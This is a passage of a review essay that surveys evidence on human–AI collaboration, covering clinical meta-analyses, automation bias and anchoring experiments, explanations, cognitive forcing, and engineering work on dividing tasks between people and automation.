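Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, tried to pool the clinical evidence available by June 2025. Ten studies qualified, and few of them measured the same thing:

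- Two studies measured accuracy. Together they suggest that clinicians with AI were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with enormous harm or enormous benefit.
- Two studies gave overall scores for diagnosis or management. The average gain was 4.9 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 9.1. For a new setting, the predicted effect lies anywhere between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41.
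- Three studies measured time and found no overall difference.

The quality of medical documents improved with AI, but factual error rates remained high, at about 26–36%. In studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians using AI did not consistently outperform it. With so few studies to pool, the average adds little to the individual trial results. None of this evidence shows how AI use affects patients, which requires trials in ordinary care.

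### Creating something together

A person and an AI creating something together don't have to choose between two finished answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the person can supply the idea for an image or document while the AI fills in the routine parts. They estimated a gain of 0.19 for creative tasks from 34 effect sizes. The true gain could be zero, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

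Some later experiments found clear gains. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, players tried to guess a hidden word. Each guess was scored by how close it was in meaning, and players could see the best guess so far. Mixed groups of people and AI agents did better than groups of only people or only AI. Combining different AI systems reproduced some of the gain, so part of it probably came from variety among the guessers, whether human or AI.

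An intensive care study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, compared explanations of end-of-life care written by physicians, by a chatbot, and by physicians who revised the chatbot's drafts. Raters preferred the revised drafts, which scored 0.3 points higher than the physicians' own texts for medical validity and 1.1 points higher for empathy on five-point scales. Revision might also have improved the physicians' own first drafts, but the study did not test that.

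Teams that include people can be less accurate than all-AI teams when the task is to reproduce something exactly. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), teams had to recreate a target layout from instructions in words. Teams with a human instructor ended further from the target than all-AI teams. Most of the difference came from the proportions of individual elements, which are hard to describe in ordinary language. People also tended to describe the layout bit by bit, while most of the models described all of it in their first message.

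### One dataset with two verdicts

Whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone can depend on how researchers measure the AI's performance alone. Kong and colleagues analysed ChatBench and found that GPT-4o did better alone than with online workers. Riedl and Weidmann analysed the same dataset and concluded that the workers with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone.

| Model and analysis | AI alone | People with AI |
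|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Riedl and Weidmann | 71% | about 80% |
| GPT-4o, Kong and colleagues | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Riedl and Weidmann | 39% | about 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Kong and colleagues | 78.7% | 79.5% |

The approximate figures are the 55.5% that people scored alone plus Riedl and Weidmann's estimated gains of 24 and 16 points. The two analyses differ by 5–8 points for people with AI but by 17 and 40 points for the AI alone. They cover different subsets of the answers, but that could hardly explain a 40-point gap. A more likely reason is how the model had to answer, because models usually do much worse when they must choose an option immediately than when they can first write out their reasoning, as in a chat.

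If that is the reason, Riedl and Weidmann's baseline understates what the AI contributes to a conversation. They report that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, and take this as evidence that people did more than adopt its answers. But the AI may have been able to solve some of those questions once it had room to reason. Any experiment that reports a score for "AI alone" has to choose a prompt, and the fairest choice is the best prompt an organisation could realistically use without a person involved.

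Riedl and Weidmann's findings about differences between people depend less on this baseline. The researchers estimated each person's ability to answer questions alone and with AI. The two abilities were related, but at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI could not be predicted from how well people did alone. AI helped the weakest participants most, and narrowed the gap in performance by roughly 59%. People whose prompts showed more awareness of what information the AI had or needed also did better with it, although they were no better at answering questions alone. An organisation that picks its best unaided performers to work with AI may therefore overlook some of the people who would do best with it.

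### Whether people add less as models improve

On questions with fixed right answers, people's contribution has probably shrunk as models have improved, but the evidence is indirect. ChatBench provides a small test because it used the same kinds of question with a weaker model, Llama, and a stronger one, GPT-4o. By Riedl and Weidmann's figures, people working with the AI outscored the AI alone by about 33 points with Llama and about 9 with GPT-4o. By Kong and colleagues' figures, they outscored it by 1 point with Llama but scored 3 points below it with GPT-4o. The two analyses differ on whether people helped GPT-4o, but in both, people added less to the stronger model.

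In *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The loss was larger than in their earlier review (−0.35 compared with −0.23), but these meta-analyses can't establish whether generative AI explains the difference. The intervals overlap, the studies are almost entirely different, and leaving out the most unusual experiments reduces the newer estimate to −0.20. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data. People checked only a small amount of this work, although a second AI system found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes from 30 papers.

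Among the factors that *AutoAnalysis* highlights, only dividing the task between the person and the AI was associated with better results against both baselines. The 2024 review had only four effect sizes for divided tasks, too few to tell whether dividing the work helps. The new result is still exploratory, because the researchers tested many factors and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

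Three papers from February 2026 show how much the answer depends on the task:

- In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the best model working alone usually beat novices who used models. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, models alone scored 0.605 and the novices 0.422. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone only 0.211.
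- *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested people who managed stock with a standard optimisation algorithm, a language model that used the same algorithm, and people who received the language model's recommendations based on it. The last group scored about 10% higher than the better of the other two.
- *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared forecasts of how well new ventures would do. Combining the best human's forecasts with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave no improvement over the model alone. The researchers combined the forecasts by formula, so the result doesn't rule out a gain from discussion.

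These papers are already ten months old, and the models they tested are older. A better test would repeat the same three-way experiment with each new generation of models, using the same tasks and similar participants. No one seems to have published such a series, or any three-way results for the strongest models of late 2026.

In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested when a newer AI model asks a person for help. The AI and the person each had a figure in the same small maze. Only one figure could move per turn, the AI decided which, and the team succeeded when either figure reached the target. Playing alone, GPT 5.6 Sol solved every maze by the shortest route. In the shared game, it always moved its own figure first when its route was shorter or the two routes were equal. When the person had the shorter route, it gave them the first move 82.5% of the time, always with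 a suggested direction.

Command R, a much weaker model that solved only 22% of the mazes alone, involved the person largely regardless of who was closer. How often an AI consults people is therefore a poor measure of how well it works with them. The experiment had only four human players, all co-authors of the paper, and their advantage was a head start of two squares. In most real work, an AI has much more difficulty telling when the person has the advantage.

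## Psychological experiments on over- and underreliance

People lose accuracy with an AI for different reasons, and pooled averages don't separate them. A radiologist who accepts an AI's wrong reading may never have looked closely at the scan, or she may have looked but let the AI's answer influence what she saw. Psychologists design experiments to distinguish such causes because each needs a different remedy.

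### Attention when a machine is usually right

People struggle to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In a study published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

People can also become complacent when they have other tasks and an automated system seems reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation. One group steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the system failed to correct a fault, they were supposed to notice and step in. They caught only about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about 80% when it switched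 between high and low every ten minutes. A second group, who only had to watch the gauges, caught nearly all the failures in either case.

People can miss machine failures they are able to detect, because a machine that performs steadily gives them little reason to look. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone doesn't eliminate it. Some complacency is reasonable, since checking a reliable machine takes time from work that needs a person. It becomes a fault when people check less than they should given the machine's real error rate and the harm an error could do.

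An AI that marks suspicious areas can draw attention away from areas it leaves unmarked. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the study can't show how many cancers readers would miss in ordinary screening.

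A visible failure can restore people's attention, at least briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six small tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in two. Although the researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions, the programmers found and fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 tasks.

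Programmers fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is only weak evidence that alertness fades so fast, because the 11 tasks came from six people and the programmers overall did about equally well before and after a visible failure. Skill in the programming language had a detectable effect on how many defects people found, but experience with coding agents did not.

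### Why people miss rare errors

People looking for errors also miss a larger share of them when errors are rare. In a face-matching experiment described in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people missed 25% of mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were.

People may miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from other things, or because they demand more evidence before raising an alarm. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons of visual searches with rare and common targets. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence (a standardised shift of 1.80, with an interval from 1.46 to 2.14), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Small studies found the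 largest shifts, so the true average may be lower. Professionals and novices did not differ detectably.

Suppose a person checks 1,000 AI outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Their suspicion averages 0 for correct outputs and 2 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. They challenge an output when their suspicion passes a threshold.

| Threshold | Wrong outputs missed (of 50) | Correct outputs challenged (of 950) |
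|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 | 151 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 63 |
| 2.0 | 25 | 22 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts the total number of mistakes from 159 to 47, although the person misses three times as many wrong outputs. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible therefore has good reason to raise it. Raising it is the wrong choice only if missing a wrong output does much more harm than a false alarm, as it usually does in cancer screening.

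Feedback can make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people's thresholds shifted more when they learned the right answer after every trial, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that there was no target. The pooled experiments described earlier suggested that feedback may help people judge explanations, but those experiments seldom involved very rare errors. Some researchers have lowered people's thresholds again by inserting short bursts of searches with many targets and giving feedback only during those bursts. An organisation could do the same by planting known errors among an AI's outputs, as long as it removes them afterwards.

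A more accurate AI is usually safer, even if its supervisor misses a larger share of its errors. If an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and its supervisor misses 30% of them, 30 errors get through. If a better AI makes 10 errors and the supervisor misses half of them, 5 get through. But the supervisor catches 5 errors instead of 70 for the same amount of checking.

### Anchoring and automation bias

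A person who looks carefully may still start from the AI's answer. Anchoring is the tendency for a first value to pull later judgements towards it. In a classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. An AI's suggestion is a far better reason to change one's mind than a number from a wheel, so its pull is harder to recognise as a bias.

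In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The figures in the last column below are calculated by assuming that the published rates apply to those 40.

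| Radiologists | Right when suggestion was right | Right when suggestion was wrong | Right on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The AI's suggestions were right on 70% of the 40 mammograms, so only the very experienced group did about as well as someone who copied every suggestion. Each group also misrated about a fifth of the mammograms where the suggestion was right. Inexperienced radiologists therefore followed most of the wrong suggestions but also rejected some of the right ones, and simply urging them to trust the AI less would have led them to misrate some of the cases they got right.

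These figures are often quoted as a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20%, which overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have rated the same images alone, and the gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The suggestions were also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than in real screening systems. This gave radiologists who noticed it good reason to be suspicious, so they might have followed wrong suggestions from a more reliable system even more often.

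Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians with training in AI would resist bad advice from a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course covering how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

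Physicians offered sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If these scores average over all six cases, the loss on the three with flawed advice was probably about twice as large. The physicians were free to ignore the advice, and about 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

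The trial shows that bad AI advice can still mislead physicians who have taken the course. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it, and an untrained group might have done even worse. Like Dratsch and colleagues, the researchers compared good advice with bad and had no group without AI.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did measure unaided accuracy. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, some with an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. The clinicians were right 73% of the time alone and 61.7% with the biased AI. That 11-point loss is harm in the strict sense, but much smaller than the 60-point gap in the mammography study.

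Bad advice from people may do as much damage as bad advice from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by similar amounts under both labels. If that holds generally, much of what researchers call automation bias is the ordinary tendency to follow advice, and hospitals could expect similar errors when a confident senior colleague is wrong.

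### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

In other experiments, people were too reluctant to use a machine's advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to use business students' applications to forecast how well the students would do. Participants could earn money for accuracy and had to choose in advance whether to rely on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Before choosing, some saw how the model had done on practice cases, some saw how they had done themselves, and others saw both or neither. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them, and they forgave their own errors more readily than the model's.

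In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference, for algorithmic advice over human advice. In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everyone received the same number, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, people moved 45% of the way towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm and 30% when told it came from other people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 140 pounds and received advice of 160 would end at 149 if told the advice came from an algorithm, or 146 if told it came from other people.

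| | *Algorithm Aversion* | *Algorithm Appreciation* |
|---|---|---|
| Had people seen the algorithm make mistakes? | yes, in the groups that avoided it | no |
| What was the alternative? | usually their own forecasts | other people's advice |
| How could people respond? | all or nothing | by moving part of the way |

These differences explain most of the conflict between the two sets of experiments. In the aversion experiments, people who had seen no results usually chose the model. In the appreciation experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters in those experiments also gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

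The two findings are also compatible because they use different standards for reliance. People can rely on an algorithm more than on human advisers, which is appreciation in Logg's sense, and still rely on it too little. The advice in the weight experiment was an average of several hundred earlier guesses, so a rational person would have moved nearly all the way towards it. People moved 45% of the way, which was further than they moved for human advisers but still much too little.

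Dietvorst and colleagues later found that letting people slightly adjust each of a model's forecasts reduced their aversion to using it. About three-quarters chose to use the model when they could make these adjustments, compared with only about a third when they could not alter the forecasts. The adjustments made the forecasts a little worse, but people who made them still did better than those who had rejected the model. This benefit depends on the model being better than the person to begin with.

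Neither line of work closely resembles a conversation with a modern chatbot, which can give reasons and answer objections. Most users have seen chatbots make mistakes, yet in the ChatBench data people sided with GPT-4o in most disagreements. People evidently keep relying on some kinds of AI after seeing them make a mistake.

### Whose confidence to follow

When two people disagree, they often go with whoever seems surer. Bahrami and colleagues studied this in pairs in *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010). Each person saw two brief displays and decided which one contained a slightly brighter patch. If they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. Pairs did better than their better member when their eyesight for the task was similar, but worse when it was very different.

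The researchers explained this with a model in which each person reports how strong their evidence seems by their own standards, and the pair treats equal confidence as equally trustworthy. If a member's sensitivity is s, so that their accuracy alone is Φ(s), and their errors are independent, then

pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2.

Two equally sensitive members gain 41% in sensitivity by working as a pair. But if the weaker member's sensitivity is less than about 41% of the stronger one's (√2 − 1), the pair does worse than its stronger member. By this rule, a person would need to be right at least 64% of the time to help an AI that is right 80% of the time. That threshold would rise to 75% for an AI that is right 95% of the time, and to 83% for one that is right 99% of the time. A person below the threshold can report their confidence honestly and still make the pair less accurate than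 the AI alone, because the pair gives their "fairly sure" the same weight as the AI's.

Showing people an AI's confidence changes when they rely on it. In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), people predicted from census profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000. Those who saw the AI's confidence followed its predictions more when confidence was high and less when it was low. Their final accuracy hardly improved, though, because they had little to contribute on the cases where the AI was unsure.

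People seldom notice when an AI's stated confidence is miscalibrated, and it can mislead them about when to take the AI's advice. Jingshu Li and colleagues (2024) gave people advice from an AI whose stated confidence was too high, too low or about right. The overconfident AI led people to accept more wrong advice, and the underconfident one led them to reject more correct advice. Telling people about the miscalibration helped them notice it but also made them trust the AI less, so they began to reject correct advice.

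People also misjudge their own performance. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that participants who overestimated how well they did on logic questions tended to rely too little on an AI. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers were overconfident about their work with an AI, rating their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed a hidden defect.

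Asking those programmers how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they felt. Ratings of thoroughness averaged 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people caught one defect and missed another, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings can be compared only within one person, because someone who always gives high ratings doesn't necessarily check more than someone who gives low ones. People who found a defect also had to fix it, and that extra work may have made them feel more thorough.

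### Showing how reliable the advice is

If people can't tell when an AI is likely to be wrong, a designer can try to warn them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning after their first trial, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a percentage and a red, amber or green light. The percentage and light were based on ratings of the recommendation by three language models from different families.

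Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging, but the improvement could be anywhere from trivial to large. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the lights together, so we can't tell from the trial which of them helped.

It may also be an easy test for the lights, because the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in an otherwise good answer, and other models could probably spot many of them. The overlap between two models' errors in the earlier AI safety judgements suggests that errors a model makes by itself are more likely than planted ones to mislead other models. If the models shared an error, the light would be green, and a physician who had learned to rely on it might check less than one with no light.

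### When explanations help

Designers have long hoped that an AI's explanations would let people see when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with about 1,600 online workers. The workers either answered law school admission questions or judged whether beer and book reviews were positive. The researchers chose AI systems about as accurate as the workers, so that both had something to contribute. Some workers saw the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or an expert's written argument for the answer.

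On the review tasks, workers who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than workers alone or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve performance further. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the benefit and harm roughly cancelled out.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence...*, compared advice with and without explanations in 11 experimental conditions. Explanations improved performance by an estimated 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. In a new setting, the effect could plausibly be between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations might substantially harm or help performance, depending on the task.

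Explanations also did little to protect clinicians from a biased AI's errors in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were right 61.7% of the time when they saw only the biased AI's prediction and 63.9% when they also saw an explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) did find a benefit. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. In the table, "followed"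 means the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's first choice, and the ranges reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was also correct.

| Format | GPT-4 right | Radiologists followed right diagnosis | Radiologists followed wrong diagnosis | Gain over no AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 (not significant) |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 (not significant) |
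| Step by step | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors, but their data support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only an answer. They did better mainly because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step and because they accepted more of its right answers.

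To separate the effect of the format from that of the model's accuracy, the researchers looked at the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists scored 90% with the answer only, 96% with the list and 94% with the reasoning, compared with 78% without AI. The reasoning had no significant advantage over the other two formats. A different analysis of all the cases, adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, still favoured the reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists did better with the reasoning output, but much weaker evidence that the explanation caused the improvement. GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists.

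That last result helps explain why the experiment's findings differ from those of Bansal and colleagues' study. An explanation that makes people accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, helps if the AI is better than they are, as GPT-4 was here, but not if it is only as good as they are.

Explanations can also help people reject wrong answers if they make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people find the exit of a maze with an AI's suggestion. On easy mazes, people could check the answer themselves, and explanations made little difference. On hard ones, people who were shown the suggested path could quickly see whether it ran through a wall, and they followed fewer wrong suggestions. Highlighting words in a review doesn't help in this way, because someone can agree that the words sound positive and still not know whether the overall judgement is right. A chain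 of medical reasoning can be partly checked, since a radiologist can compare some of its steps with the scan.

### Making people think first

Another remedy is to make people think before they can rely on the AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, called such designs cognitive forcing. In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right about three-quarters of the time. In one design, people had to decide before seeing the suggestion and could then change their minds. In another, the suggestion appeared after a 30-second wait. In a third, it appeared only if they asked for it.

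People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared straight away. They still followed some, and when the AI was wrong they did worse than people without AI. The designs that reduced overreliance most were also the ones people liked least, and users who dislike a tool may find ways around it. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so the users who most need them may benefit least. The waiting design would also add more than four hours to a job with 500 decisions.

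Research on medical images supports having readers examine an image before they see the computer's marks. *The message matters* summarises experiments in which correct marks helped readers find cancers, but readers missed more cancers when the marks failed than when they had no marks. According to *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, this overreliance is stronger when the marks are present from the start than when they appear after the reader has made an initial decision.

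Research on diagnosis suggests the opposite. Spitzer and colleagues cite findings that suggestions improve physicians' accuracy if physicians see them before forming a hypothesis, but have little effect afterwards. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians did better on the final diagnosis and next steps when they saw the AI's analysis first. The radiologists in the knee MRI study committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and they kept most of their wrong answers even when the AI was right.

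The two sets of results measure different errors. Once people have committed to an answer, they are less likely to give it up, which protects them from bad advice and also stops them from taking good advice. In the earlier example of 100 cases, only the AI was right on 20 and only the person on 12. Suppose a remedy lowers the rate at which people accept wrong advice by a and the rate at which they accept right advice by b. In the cases where exactly one of them is right, the pair's score changes by

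12a − 20b.

The remedy helps only if it reduces acceptance of wrong advice by more than 1.67 times as many percentage points as it reduces acceptance of right advice. If it cuts acceptance of wrong advice by 30 points and of right advice by 10, the pair gets 1.6 more cases right. If it cuts both by 20 points, the pair gets 1.6 fewer right. The condition is harder to meet when the AI is more accurate. Few experiments report both reductions for the same remedy, and a fall in overreliance alone doesn't show whether the pair became more accurate.

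## Engineering tests of people and machines as one system

With explanations, warnings and delayed advice, the AI still advises and a person still decides. Engineers can also change which parts of the job the machine does. They have argued since the 1950s about how to divide the work, and they test each division by running people and machines together and observing what happens when something fails.

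### The Fitts list

In 1951, a group of American psychologists led by Paul Fitts wrote a report on the future of air traffic control. It included 11 statements about what people and machines each do better, which became known as the Fitts list.

| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| detecting very faint sights and sounds | responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely |
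| perceiving patterns | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising | storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his colleagues qualified their list, which taken literally means that a designer should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do, and their caution was justified, since AI now does several of the things in the left-hand column very well. They also mentioned cost, training and the upkeep of people's skills as considerations.

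De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a theory of how designers actually divide work. Designers usually give a task to a machine once it can do the task better than a person. If this becomes a rule for designing new systems, people keep only the tasks that nobody has yet managed to automate, whether or not these add up to a job that a person can do well. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automation may expand the operator's problems instead of removing them.

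Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, object to dividing work between people and machines by comparing their abilities. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that automation changes how people work, so it can't replace one part of a job and leave the rest as it was. For example, a night nurse who reads every patient's chart gradually learns how each patient is doing. If a program checks the charts and flags only the worrying ones, she has fewer to read, but she must now also notice when the program has missed someone, without the background knowledge she used to get from reading them all.

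De Winter and Dodou reply that engineers can't use theories about cooperation between people and machines to decide whether to automate a particular function, and that these theories are hard to prove wrong. The complaint is fair, because someone has to decide what the program will do. But no one can predict from a list of abilities how well the nurse will do her new task, so someone has to test her and the program together.

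### Four stages of a task

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a more detailed scheme that divides a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. The table applies this scheme to monitoring hospital patients at night.

| Stage | A little automation | A lot of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | sensors record vital signs, and the nurse reads them all | the program chooses which patients' signs to show |
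| Analysing it | the program draws a trend line | the program calculates each patient's risk of an emergency |
| Choosing an action | the program lists possible responses | the program decides to call the emergency team unless the nurse objects |
| Carrying it out | the nurse sends a call that the program has drafted | the program makes the call |

A hospital could automate the analysis completely and still leave every decision to the nurse. A reader would therefore learn little about what she does from the phrase "70% automated."

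Some practitioners have found such schemes hard to use. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* describes airlines that wrote policies based on fixed levels of automation and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, and the combinations don't form a single scale from less to more automation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. These objections apply most strongly to a single scale for a whole system. With the four stages, a designer at least has to specify which part of the work the machine is taking over, and that matters when the machine fails.

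### When the automation stops working

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the designs within each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that results rose with every increase in automation, −1 means that they fell with every increase, and 0 means no consistent relation.

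| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next. The workload result was too weak to distinguish clearly from chance, but the other three results support the lumberjack effect, in which more automation helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it stops. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. The method uses only ranks, so it can't show how large the loss is.

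The best-known finding comes from six of the experiments, which compared designs on either side of the step from analysing information to choosing the action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose each action themselves keep track of the situation, so they are readier to take over. They recommend keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever a return to manual control would be a serious concern.

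That advice is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group. In these experiments, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped and people had to do its work by hand. An AI adviser more often fails by giving a wrong answer that looks just like its right ones, and the pooled experiments provide much less evidence about that kind of failure.

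### Experts in a nuclear simulator

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. In the other four, more automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another and made no consistent difference in two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured what happened after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work, but so few such studies exist that there is also little evidence against it.

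*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) used data from a more realistic experiment. Licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire nuclear control room. They carried out test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with a computerised system that did one of three increasing amounts of the work. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload and performance in failures showed none of the predicted changes.

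Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that the wrong part failed, because a valve in the plant didn't close while the computerised system kept working. This is like testing whether drivers have come to depend on satellite navigation by closing a road while leaving the navigation on. A working computerised system might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve.

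They also object that the measure of situation awareness tested operators on which readings were important, when in an emergency operators would need to know what the readings were. They add that with only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and that the operators themselves reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased.

The objection about the valve is the most damaging. The experiment gives some reason to think that automation need not make expert crews worse at handling faults in the plant, but it can't show how they would cope if the procedure system itself failed or gave them a wrong step. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the lumberjack effect holds in complex real work.

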